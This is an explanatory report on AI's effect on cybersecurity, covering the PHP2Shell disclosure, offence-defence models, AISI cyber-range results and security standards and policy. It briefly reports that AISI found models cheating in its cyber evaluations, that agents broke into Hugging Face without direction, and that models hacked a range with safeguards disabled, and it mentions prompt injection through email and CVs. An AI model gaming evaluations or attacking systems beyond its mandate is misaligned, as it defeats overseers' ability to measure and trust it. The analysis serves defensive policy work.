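Other projects have had better experiences. The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) describes how a security engineer scanned projects written in PHP, a programming language for websites, and prepared tests that reproduced each finding. The maintainers then judged the findings and handled disclosure at their own pace. The engineer reported only one negative encounter. The work went better because a paid person did the preparation and the maintainers controlled the timing.

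### The PHP emergency of October 2026

About 70% of websites use PHP, so flaws in the language itself put many servers at risk. According to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), PHP's maintainers had known of one underlying weakness since 2024 but hadn't treated it as urgent, and nobody had shown how to exploit it.

Researchers at Calif, a Californian security firm in OpenAI's programme, began auditing PHP with GPT-5.6 Sol on 30 July 2026. They reported a flaw to the PHP team on 11 August and sent a working demonstration three days later, according to OKDIARIO's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje que mueve el 70%* (2026). Wiz found the flaw separately, and partly by accident. One of its researchers had asked an AI agent to test whether a known WordPress weakness also affected Drupal, another system for building websites. After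 eight hours, the agent reported that it didn't, but that PHP itself had a problem. The researcher at first assumed that the model was mistaken, according to UA.News' *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*.

The two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker take over a server without logging in. About 15 people from the PHP team and rival companies worked on the repair. It took two months because it required major changes to the core of PHP, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). The group kept the flaws secret and planned to publish them together with the patch, as is usual in coordinated disclosure. Meanwhile, it warned companies such as Amazon and Cloudflare, which could block attacks on their customers' websites, and gave suppliers of Linux software the patches in advance.

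Each extra recipient made a leak more likely. On 20 October a self-employed consultant posted the flaws' CVE numbers on the forum Hacker News. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that he apologised and said a contact had told him there was no embargo. Others leaked the news too, and the software supplier Chainguard released a fix more than six hours early. The PHP team published its emergency patches on 21 October, a day earlier than planned.

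Britain's NCSC urged organisations to consider taking systems offline if they couldn't fix them immediately, according to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026). The British government took 32 services offline, largely as a precaution, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. Parts of Wikipedia also stopped working, and the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis closed its economic data site.

Attackers moved quickly to exploit the flaw. Richter (2026), in *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites*, quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, who counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and millions by that evening. Calif made things worse by mistakenly publishing a video of its attack. Cloudflare's counts don't show how many attempts succeeded, and some attempts may have come from researchers testing for the flaw. Amazon said attackers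 were exploiting it broadly, while the PHP Foundation said on 24 October that it had seen no successful attack. Two days later, SC Media UK reported that attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but it had found no reports of mass exploitation.

Amazon later found an attempt to exploit the flaw from 17 October, three days before the forum post. It couldn't tell how the attacker had learned of the flaw, which may have been through an earlier leak or independent discovery. Since Calif and Wiz had both found the flaws within a few weeks, a criminal with a similar model might have done so too. That risk is a good reason to keep embargoes short, but a much shorter one here would have meant publishing before a patch existed.

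Installing patches remains the slowest step. According to Tom's Hardware, 73% of PHP installations were running unsupported versions. The team published patches for three of these versions, but administrators had to build them into PHP themselves or rely on a supplier. Two days after the release, the project disclosed a related flaw in the fully patched versions.

### Who gets early access, and who pays

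Ed Skoudis, president of the SANS Technology Institute, argues in IT Brew's *Security pros see Anthropic’s AI assistance as boost for bug fixers* (2026) that defenders should get the strongest models first so they can remove flaws before attackers have models as good. In the same article, Nick Reese of New York University warns that a collection of undisclosed flaws is a valuable target for spies and criminals. His warning supports strict security conditions and quick reporting, but it is a weak argument against looking for the flaws, which exist anyway.

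A bigger limitation is that the head start may be short. Ryan Austin, who found the PHP flaws for Calif, says he used no model or tool that others couldn't get. Early access is therefore most useful to organisations that can quickly repair the flaws they find and whose software many people depend on.

Glasswing's first partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, which meet that test but already have large security teams. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that the company began offering scans by Mythos 5 to business customers in August. Customers receive the findings but have no direct access to the model. This seems a sensible compromise, because a small supplier can learn about its own flaws without gaining a general hacking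 tool.

Funding is the harder problem. The PHP Foundation, for example, has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. Anthropic has promised $35 million for open-source security in credits for using its models. The credits can help with drafting patches and sorting reports, but they may also pay for more scanning, and they don't give maintainers an income.

Companies that build products on curl or PHP gain a great deal when someone fixes flaws in that software, but each has little reason to pay for the repairs while others might. AI developers gain from publicising the flaws they find, while maintainers do much of the work of fixing them. It would be fair to expect a developer that sends thousands of reports to pay for people who can check them, reproduce the flaws and help write the patches. Governments could reasonably contribute too, since 32 British public services went offline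 because of a fault in software their users had never heard of.

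## Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

A model that can find flaws in PHP is useful both to the people who maintain PHP and to criminals who want to break into websites. Which side gains more is a matter of the offence-defence balance, a term from the study of war for how easy it is to attack compared with defending. In cybersecurity, some people use the term to compare the costs of attacking and defending, while others use it to describe the number of successful attacks or the total harm.

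AI can move the number of successful attacks, the attackers' cost per success and the victims' total losses in different directions. Suppose fraudsters make 1,000 attempts a month against a group of companies at $10 each, 2% succeed, and the average loss is $50,000. That makes 20 successful attacks, each costing the fraudsters $500, and $1 million in losses. AI then cuts the cost of an attempt to $1, so the fraudsters make 10,000 attempts. Better filters lower the success rate to 0.3%, and a faster SOC lowers the average loss to $20,000. Now 30 attacks succeed, at $333 each, but total losses fall to $600,000. Losses can also rise when fewer attacks succeed, if one of the victims is a supplier that thousands of companies depend on.

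Policy researchers have mostly avoided saying which side AI helps more. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity* (2024) described gains for both sides and recommended ways to tilt the balance towards defenders. It came out before any model could complete the hardest hacking tasks in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, so it now mainly records how the question looked when AI was an assistant to human hackers. Lohn's *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a CSET report of May 2025, sorted the possible effects into five groups, from changes in the digital ecosystem to strategic effects in a crisis. That approach has remained more useful because effects in one group can cancel effects in another. For example, AI may remove flaws from old code while helping programmers write much more new code for attackers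 to search.

### Why defenders might gain more

Because defenders own their systems, they can give an AI tool their source code, network plans and an ordinary employee's account, all of which an outsider would have to discover or steal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried this on its own research platform in 2026. For under £150, one model found a five-step route from an ordinary user's account to other users' data. AISI thought routine review would probably have missed it.

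Defenders can also test new code before releasing it, when attackers usually have no copy. When a developer repairs a flaw, the repair works for every customer, and an attacker who relied on that flaw has to find another. If all of this holds, making flaws easier to find should help defenders more, because attackers permanently lose each flaw that defenders find.

Owning the code gives defenders less of an advantage when the software is open source, because attackers can read it just as easily. Testing before release doesn't protect code already in use. Repairs also don't help where customers don't install them, as with the many unsupported PHP installations.

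### Why attackers might gain more

An attacker needs only one way in. If a company has 300 systems connected to the internet, and each independently has a 1% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, there is a 95% chance that at least one does. AI makes it easy to check all 300. Attackers also don't need anyone's approval. Curl's maintainers did not rush their October fix, but a criminal usually loses very little if an exploit crashes the target. Many old systems never get a patch, so an exploit for them can stay useful for years.

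Attackers' advantage of needing only one way in shrinks once they are inside. If reaching the valuable data takes ten more steps, and each has a 10% chance of raising an alarm that somebody acts on, the defenders catch the intruder 65% of the time. Not needing approval is also less of an advantage to a spy who wants to stay hidden for months and so has good reason to test carefully. The argument that old systems favor attackers is the hardest to answer, because better AI at a software company does not help a hospital that can't install the company's update, or one whose supplier has gone out of business.

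### What happens as both sides invest more

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe examined how the balance between attackers and defenders changes when both invest more. In their simple models of ground invasions and of attacks on software flaws, increases in investment favour attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. They suggested that this could help in thinking about AI, since many of its uses amount to increasing an existing capability.

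A toy calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has ten flaws. An attacker finds each one with probability a, and the defender independently finds and fixes each one with probability d. The chance that the attacker finds at least one flaw that the defender hasn't fixed is 1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^10. In the table, both sides are equally likely to find each flaw. In the last column, the defender fixes only half of the flaws it finds.

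| Chance of finding each flaw | Attacker has a way in, all found flaws fixed | Attacker has a way in, half fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 10% |
| 10% | 61% | 63% |
| 50% | 94% | 99% |
| 90% | 61% | Over 99% |
| 99% | 9% | Over 99% |

Attackers rarely find software flaws when both sides are bad at searching for them, and when both sides are excellent, defenders have usually fixed whatever attackers find. The dangerous period is in between, and it never ends if defenders can't keep up with repairs. Volunteer maintainers' backlog of repairs is therefore more worrying than the number of flaws AI has found, because defenders will eventually gain the advantage only if maintainers clear it.

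The calculation leaves out new code, which brings new flaws. Doubling the number of flaws to 20 raises the 61% at the 90% level to 85%. But the calculation also leaves out overlap between the two sides' discoveries. These aren't independent if both sides use similar models, as with the two firms that both found the PHP flaws, so a defender who searches first may well remove the flaws an attacker would have found.

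### The race between exploit and patch

After a developer discloses a flaw, attackers race to write an exploit before customers install the patch. If the exploit appears on day E and a customer installs the patch on day P, the customer is exposed for P − E days, or not at all if they install the patch before the exploit appears.

| Case | Exploit appears | Patch installed | Days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
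| Before AI | Day 5 | Day 30 | 25 |
| AI speeds up both sides | Day 1 | Day 10 | 9 |
| AI speeds up only attackers | Day 1 | Day 30 | 29 |
| AI speeds up only defenders | Day 5 | Day 10 | 5 |

In this example, when both sides speed up, attackers become five times as fast and defenders only three times as fast, yet exposure falls by nearly two-thirds. The change in exposure depends on how many days each side saves, and defenders had more days to save. Attackers who wait for disclosure can gain at most five days, while customers can eliminate all 25.

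Fewer days of exposure don't guarantee fewer successful attacks. If AI also lets attackers try about 2.8 times as many targets each day, that cancels out the fall from 25 days of exposure to nine. An average can also hide large differences between customers. If four-fifths of customers install the patch on day 10 and the rest never do, then over the first 90 days the first group is exposed for nine days and the second for 89. The average is 25 days, the same as before AI, even though the first group is much better off and the second is worse off.

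Attackers may also find the flaw before disclosure, in which case E is negative. The attempt Amazon found against PHP came four days before the emergency patches, so a company that installed its patch the day after release had been exposed for at least five days. Faster patching would not have prevented most of that exposure. Such a company has to rely on blocking access to systems that don't need to be public, or on noticing the intruder.

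### AISI's simulated networks

Since April 2026, AISI has published a series of tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small corporate network with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, includes industrial equipment. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no planted route for the attacker to find.

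| Published in 2026 | Model | Network | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
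| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The April results come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and the May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Mathur reports the December counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Those counts leave out one GPT-6 Astra run that an unrelated technical fault cut short.

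Zero Energy has three separately managed Windows networks, including one for research. The models had to recover the scrambled password of the research network's main administrator. AISI told them only this goal and gave them no login details. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the models designed experiments to test their hypotheses about the protected services, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

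Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Such a large error by specialist testers is evidence of how fast these abilities are growing. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its estimate the previous November was eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though the estimates for the longest tasks rest on only six examples.

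The Zero Energy test has substantial limits. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that the testers had disabled the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. Help Net Security lists other limits. The range had automatic protection on its machines but no SOC and nobody responding to the attack. One important Windows defence for stored passwords was switched off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. A configuration error also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.

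The test therefore covered the middle of an attack but not the initial break-in or detection, the two stages where a well-run company puts much of its effort. The 23 successful runs were also all on the same network, so they show that the Astra models can solve Zero Energy reliably, but not what share of real networks the models could take over.

Some of the test's limits may have led it to understate what the models can do. AISI described its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and it didn't test how much better the models would do with a skilled person guiding them. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, discussed the results in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Infosecurity Magazine reported his view that they were not evidence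 that a model could evade a capable SOC. He also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and that it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves. That view is reasonable, because a network with old software and no monitoring would lack most of the defences included in the test, and would have no SOC either.

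Results on real software are more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the company's hard challenges on real systems, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category. GPT-6 Astra did worse on medium challenges (30%) than on hard ones, so the categories may not match what is difficult for a model.

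Safeguards on closed models keep some attackers from using these abilities, but perhaps not for long. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found in July that the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the same lag applies to GPT-6 Astra, whose safety report OpenAI published in September, a comparable open model would arrive between January and April 2027. The NCSC expects one during 2027. It could take longer, because AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open models would repeat the larger jumps that closed models made in the spring. The lag gives defenders time to find and fix flaws with the better models first.

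### How the NCSC's forecasts have fared

The NCSC has published several forecasts of AI's effect on attacks. *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) covered the next two years, and *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* came out in May 2025. The table compares their main judgements with what had happened by December 2026.

| Judgement | Made in | How it has held up |
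|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over two years | January 2024 | Serious incidents rose, then fell; AI's share of them is unknown |
| Advanced uses are unlikely before 2025 and will mostly need skilled, well-funded attackers | January 2024 | Held on timing; the need for skill is now less certain |
| AI will almost certainly shorten the time from disclosure to exploitation | May 2025 | Fits the PHP case, but one case can't establish a trend |
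| Fully automated, advanced attacks from start to finish are unlikely before 2027 | May 2025 | Looks too cautious |

The first judgement is the hardest to score. The NCSC counted 89 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2024 and 204 in the following year. ITPro reports that the count fell to 80 in the year to August 2026, out of 337 incidents that needed the NCSC's support. The rise fits the forecast, but the fall came in a year when models became far better at hacking. A few large campaigns can greatly change such small counts, and the latest count ends before OpenAI released the Astra models. Even so, an argument that the rise to 204 proves AI favours attackers would also need to explain the fall to 80.

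The 2024 forecast did well on timing. AISI says no model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them. The 2025 judgement about fully automated attacks has done worse. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a human attacker directing them, and five months later the Astra models took over a hardened network in simulation. Neither case was a complete, deliberate attack by a criminal or a state, so the judgement may still be correct if read strictly. It was also less confident than it sounds, because "unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25 to 35% on the probability scale that British intelligence analysts use.

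The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, published in autumn 2026, extends the forecasts to 2028. The Annual Review 2026, published alongside it, says AI-powered malware will probably feature in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028, according to *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the trade association techUK. The summary also reports an expectation that states will be able to use AI in their operations by then. Taken literally, this is weaker than the NCSC's view in January 2024 that attackers of every kind were already using AI, so the summary has presumably left out a qualification.

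The forecast about ransomware is better than most earlier ones because it names an event and a deadline, but "AI-powered" could cover anything from malware that an LLM helped to write to an agent that picks its own targets. News of current attacks has the same problem. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions "AI-enabled", and some of the department's services were still offline a week later, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. We can't tell from that description whether the attack would have failed without AI.

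The jumps in AI ability that AISI measured in April prompted international warnings, including a joint statement from the Five Eyes cyber agencies in June. The agencies agree with the NCSC's forecasts, but this adds little independent evidence because the NCSC is one of them and they share intelligence.

### Old weaknesses, exploited faster

techUK quotes the Annual Review's central claim as "AI did not create these cyber security weaknesses; it revealed them". The NCSC's *Cyber chief* says "tech on the cheap" left longstanding weaknesses that AI can now uncover. Most successful attacks still use known flaws, weak passwords or deception, and 88% of incidents at large organisations began through one of four familiar routes.

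This is strong evidence about where most companies should spend their money, but weaker evidence about AI. The four routes are broad categories, so exploiting a public-facing application includes attacks through previously unknown flaws as well as flaws that have had a patch for five years. The figures also stop at the end of August 2026, before PHP2Shell and Zero Energy. In Zero Energy, the models found routes that the designers had not planted, in a network built to resist them.

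AI can also make existing weaknesses worth exploiting, as well as reveal them. A badly configured server may have been safe for ten years because breaking into it would have taken a skilled person three days and the data wasn't worth three days' pay. If a model can do the work for $168, the attack could become worthwhile, and AI would be as much a cause of it as the bad configuration. Haigh seems to accept something like this, since he advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

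The NCSC's claim is therefore right for the large number of organisations with poor basic security, but incomplete for those that already do the basics well. Haigh recommends removing unnecessary internet access, fixing vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, monitoring continuously, and taking systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them. As he says, none of this is new. Fixing vulnerabilities within hours is much harder than it sounds, because an untested patch can break the service it protects. That deadline suits a company whose cloud provider updates its software automatically far better than it suits a hospital with 15-year-old equipment.

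On present evidence, AI probably helps organisations that can test their own systems and install fixes quickly, and hurts those that can't. Whether total harm rises or falls depends on how many organisations are in each group and how many people rely on the slower ones.

### Measurements that would settle the dispute

The easiest part to measure is how quickly attackers exploit flaws and defenders patch them. Researchers could take a random sample of serious flaws each quarter and record when working exploits first appeared and how long machines in a fixed sample stayed unpatched. They should publish figures for the slowest tenth of machines to be patched as well as the average, because attackers are most likely to find those machines and the average doesn't show how long they stay unpatched. If exposure falls even for these machines, the case that AI helps defenders more becomes much stronger.

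Decoy servers would help measure the volume of attacks. If researchers keep a set of identical decoys online for years, a rise in successful break-ins can't come from companies connecting more machines or reporting more incidents. Decoys would miss attacks aimed at particular victims, so investigators also need to record how each real intrusion began. They could note whether a patch existed, for how long, and any evidence that AI did something the attacker couldn't have done without it. After a few years, researchers could use those records to test the NCSC's claim about old weaknesses directly.

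AISI plans to test future models from outside and inside an updated version of Zero Energy. Adding defenders would be more informative. A range could run the same attack against no SOC, a human SOC and a SOC with AI assistance, using dozens of differently built networks instead of one. The range's designers would have to check how the models succeeded, because AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. A separate experiment could give some skilled attackers and defenders an AI model and others only ordinary tools, then compare how often each group of attackers breaks in and how often each group of defenders stops them.

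Harm is the hardest to measure, because companies conceal losses and one disaster can outweigh thousands of small frauds. Insurers hold some of the best data. If they reported losses per insured company, along with each company's size and the age of its systems, researchers could see whether losses were growing mainly among organisations that patch slowly. Without that detail, a steady total could hide a large fall in losses at well-defended companies and an equally large rise everywhere else.

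## How institutes present these problems to policymakers

Policymakers usually read summaries by institutes rather than test reports on simulated networks or papers on adversarial examples. Each summary starts from an idea of what kind of problem AI security is, and four are common: ordinary software security with additions, a new class of flaw that nobody can fully fix, the protection of a national asset, and a race with attackers. All four are partly true, but they lead governments to spend money on different things.

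### Four presentations and what they hide

The main example of the first idea is the NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which cyber agencies from 18 countries issued together in November 2023. The agencies accept that AI has "novel security vulnerabilities", but their advice closely follows existing guidance on writing secure software. For example, they tell companies to treat third-party models as untrusted code and open them in an isolated environment, which protects well against the malicious pickle files on Hugging Face.

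A government that sees the problem this way will give the job to its existing cyber agency and extend its existing rules. That is quick and cheap, and it suits most recorded flaws, since two-thirds of the AI-related CVE entries that Maugeri counted were for traditional flaws. But it can leave a minister thinking that a supplier who follows good practice will produce a model that attackers can't fool, which no supplier can promise.

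In *Hacking AI*, the 2020 CSET primer, Lohn started from the unfixable flaws. To show how easy an attack was, he altered a photo of Healy Hall, a Georgetown University building, using openly published methods and free computing from Google. An image classifier was 85.8% confident that the original showed a castle and 99.9% confident that the altered photo, which looks the same to a person, showed a triceratops.

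Lohn told policymakers to decide case by case whether the benefits of machine learning justified the risks, and to expect new defences to help only for a short time. He thought robustness would come mainly from the surrounding system, through redundant components and people who could intervene. He also argued that the United States would often lose more than it gained from attacking other countries' models, partly because attacks might alienate the people who develop the technology.

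Lohn's advice about surrounding systems has held up best. It is close to what the NCSC now recommends for LLMs, although he wrote it nearly two years before the term "prompt injection" existed. The triceratops demonstration is less useful as a guide to policy. It used a white-box attack on a public classifier, so it doesn't show how well a model behind an API would resist attack, or how often anyone attempts one. A policymaker who remembers only that AI flaws are permanent may neglect those a supplier could fix quickly, such as a server that doesn't check who is sending it requests.

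The third idea, protecting a national asset, underlies RAND's security levels for model weights. It leads governments towards guarded data centres, staff vetting and perhaps public funding. This approach suits the few companies that train frontier models, but it does almost nothing to help a hospital whose AI assistant follows instructions in a stranger's email. It also encourages officials to see outside researchers as a risk, even though many of them are finding flaws.

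The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, describe a race between attackers and defenders in *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026). Their experts expect attackers to gain more in the near term, because AI shortens key stages of an attack and makes sophisticated attacks easier. They see the policy challenge as speeding up the move to a period when defences can scale better. CSIS, a Washington think tank, similarly urges Congress in its strategy *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* to fund work by open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities.

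Describing cybersecurity as a race helps organisations that patch slowly get the funding they need. It also makes buying AI tools look like the safe choice. The National Academies warn that failing to adopt AI defences would leave critical infrastructure exposed, but they found no widely accepted way to evaluate what AI can do in cybersecurity. Without one, an agency in a hurry could buy a tool that does little. Generative AI also brings its own risks.

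A health minister might have money for only one measure to protect the AI assistants in hospitals. Under the first idea, the minister would make suppliers patch faster. Under the second, the minister would limit what the assistants may do, and under the fourth, buy AI to monitor them. The third offers no useful guidance. For an assistant that reads mail from outside the hospital, limiting what it may do is the best first step, because the limits still work when an attacker fools the model. For the hospital's other computers, the minister should pay for faster patching.

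### From joint guidelines to a European standard

The 2023 guidelines became the starting point for a British code of practice and then for two ETSI standards. The table shows what changed at each step.

| Document | Date | What changed | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC-led guidelines | November 2023 | First joint advice, in four stages from design to operation | No |
| UK code of practice | January 2025 | 13 principles with duties for named roles, and a fifth stage for retiring a system | No |
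| ETSI TS 104 223 | April 2025 | The code becomes an international specification with 72 provisions | Only if a contract or law refers to it |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | January 2026 | National standards bodies approve it as a European Standard | As above, but those bodies must adopt it as a national standard |

The guidelines' most important decision was asking providers of AI components to take responsibility for the security of customers further down the supply chain. The agencies observed that users usually can't see enough of an AI system to judge its risks. Where a provider can't remove a risk, it should tell those customers about it and advise them how to use the component safely. This division of responsibility is sensible, especially for flaws that nobody can patch.

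Britain's science and technology department, DSIT, consulted on a draft code in 2024. Of the 123 responses, 80% supported the department's plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard. Because respondents chose to reply, this figure doesn't show what most companies thought. Many respondents wanted help putting the code into practice, according to DSIT's *AI cyber security* (2025), so the department also published an implementation guide.

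Compliance with the code is easier to check than compliance with the agencies' earlier advice. In 2023 the agencies advised providers whose AI triggers actions, such as changing files, to "apply appropriate restrictions to the possible actions". The code makes developers and operators responsible for giving an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and for assessing the risks of those permissions. A customer can ask to see that assessment. Neither document defines how much access is too much for, say, an assistant that reads email from strangers.

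The two ETSI steps changed the status of the advice far more than its content. A government code has little influence abroad, but a buyer in any country can write an ETSI standard into a contract. When one is approved as a European Standard, national standards bodies must also withdraw any conflicting national standards.

### NIST's profile and control overlays

NIST's Cyber AI Profile is broader than the ETSI standards because it also covers companies' use of AI for defence and attackers' use of AI. It builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a list of outcomes an organisation should achieve, such as knowing which systems it owns and recovering after an attack.

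For the company with the mail filter and the assistant, the Profile's "secure" part would include limiting what the assistant can send, and "defend" would include the filter itself. "Thwart", which even a company that uses no AI needs, might mean preparing staff for a phone call that fakes the chief executive's voice.

Megas and colleagues released the preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until the end of January. According to NIST, participants at a workshop on 14 January asked for more examples involving agents, and for guidelines that weren't so specific that they would soon go out of date. These requests conflict, and small organisations, which the participants particularly wanted to help, probably need the detail more. The workshop and the comment period produced over 1,400 comments.

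NIST (2026) then held three online working sessions in April and May. One covered agents and zero trust, an approach in which a network checks every request, including those from inside it. In August NIST published Megas, Cuthill and colleagues' *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (2026), which lists governance and the Profile's stability over time among the main concerns.

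The project is now called the Cyber SI Profile because of the September order on "super intelligence". NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page lists its status as "Reviewing Comments", and the next step is the Initial Public Draft. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Roadmap* (2025) shows another workshop after that draft, and possibly a second public draft, before the final version. The final Profile must therefore still be some way off, and companies will have to plan for much of 2027 without it.

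US federal agencies choose security measures from a NIST catalogue called SP 800-53, and an overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)* lists five planned use cases: LLM assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. NIST says organisations may borrow "as many – or as few" of the suggestions as they like.

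NIST's overlays are late. The agency had hoped to issue a first public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. A year later, the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), offered only an annotated outline for predictive AI. Starting with predictive AI was defensible, since it made up most industrial use in early 2025. But companies have since connected agents to their mail and code, and the overlays for agents would help them most. Until those appear, the Five Eyes guidance on agents is the closest official substitute.

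### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The systems must resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned data, poisoned models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

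Under the EU AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its use. Software that screens job applications is generally high-risk, so the provider of a tool like the NCSC's CV checker would have to guard against hidden instructions in a CV. Article 15 doesn't name prompt injection, but it covers inputs designed to cause a mistake, and prompt injection fits that description well enough. An assistant that summarises office mail would usually not be high-risk, even though an attacker might do more damage through it.

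Article 15 was due to apply to listed uses such as recruitment in August 2026. Amendments passed this year postponed that to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as toys and lifts, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Without those standards, providers have very little guidance on what Article 15 means by "appropriate".

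ETSI EN 304 223 is a European Standard on securing AI, but following it doesn't give a provider the legal presumption that it complies with the law. Only a harmonised standard, one that the European Commission has requested and formally cited, does that. Two other European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the harmonised standard on AI cybersecurity. A provider that meets the ETSI standard may therefore still have to show separately that it complies.

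National authorities enforce Article 15, while ENISA publishes guidance and prepares certification schemes when the Commission asks for them. If a scheme covers the requirements of Article 15, regulators must presume that a certified system meets them. ENISA also helps run the reporting system under another law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which since September 2026 has required makers of digital products to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. That duty may improve security sooner than Article 15 will, because it already applies and doesn't depend on anyone defining "appropriate".

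### GAO's technology assessment

GAO published the broadest recent official study, *AI and Cybersecurity*, on 20 November 2026. Its staff reviewed literature and agency documents, interviewed people from agencies, universities and industry, and held a multi-day meeting of experts. They ran no tests, so the findings are mostly a careful summary of what specialists believe.

GAO's two example attacks are very different. In June 2026, investigators found that an attacker had several AI agents working in a kind of laboratory, where they took new techniques from security research and tested malicious code against different security products. In February of that year, an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login step. The first attack supports the idea of a race with attackers, but ordinary precautions would probably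 have stopped the second.

Most of the problems GAO's experts described for defenders concerned generative AI. They cited poor data, privacy risks, technical weaknesses in the models, outdated rules, cost, a shortage of skills and the difficulty of fitting new tools into old systems. GAO also found no widely accepted criteria for judging generative AI's abilities in either attack or defence. An agency buying an AI product therefore has no agreed way to compare suppliers' claims.

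GAO set out four goals and 16 policy options for reaching them. It calls the options a menu, and it doesn't recommend a particular set.

| Goal | Options |
|---|---|
| Close gaps in guidance and practice | Harmonise requirements; share more threat information; close gaps on AI privacy risks; apply basic security better |
| Close research gaps | Study how to adopt AI safely; improve identity management for agents; expand AI testing environments |
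| Govern AI tools throughout their life | Keep a deterministic fallback for critical functions; require human authorisation for consequential actions; match purchasing to risk; validate outputs before and during use; check that tools add value; appoint a senior person for privacy risks; restrict autonomous and nondeterministic AI in consequential functions until certified |
| Strengthen the workforce | Keep up current skills; build AI expertise |

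The last governance option is in some tension with GAO's finding about criteria, because certifying AI tools requires agreed criteria. If Congress adopted that option before anyone had agreed on them, it would amount to either a long ban or a certificate that meant little. The options on research and testing environments therefore have to come first.

**Human authorisation.** Nick Marinos, who directs GAO's cybersecurity work, argues that people are still needed because an automated system with inaccurate or incomplete data can make decisions that create new vulnerabilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*. Participants in NIST's January workshop agreed that human involvement is still the standard for accountability. But people at another NIST workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than human responders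 can react, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports.

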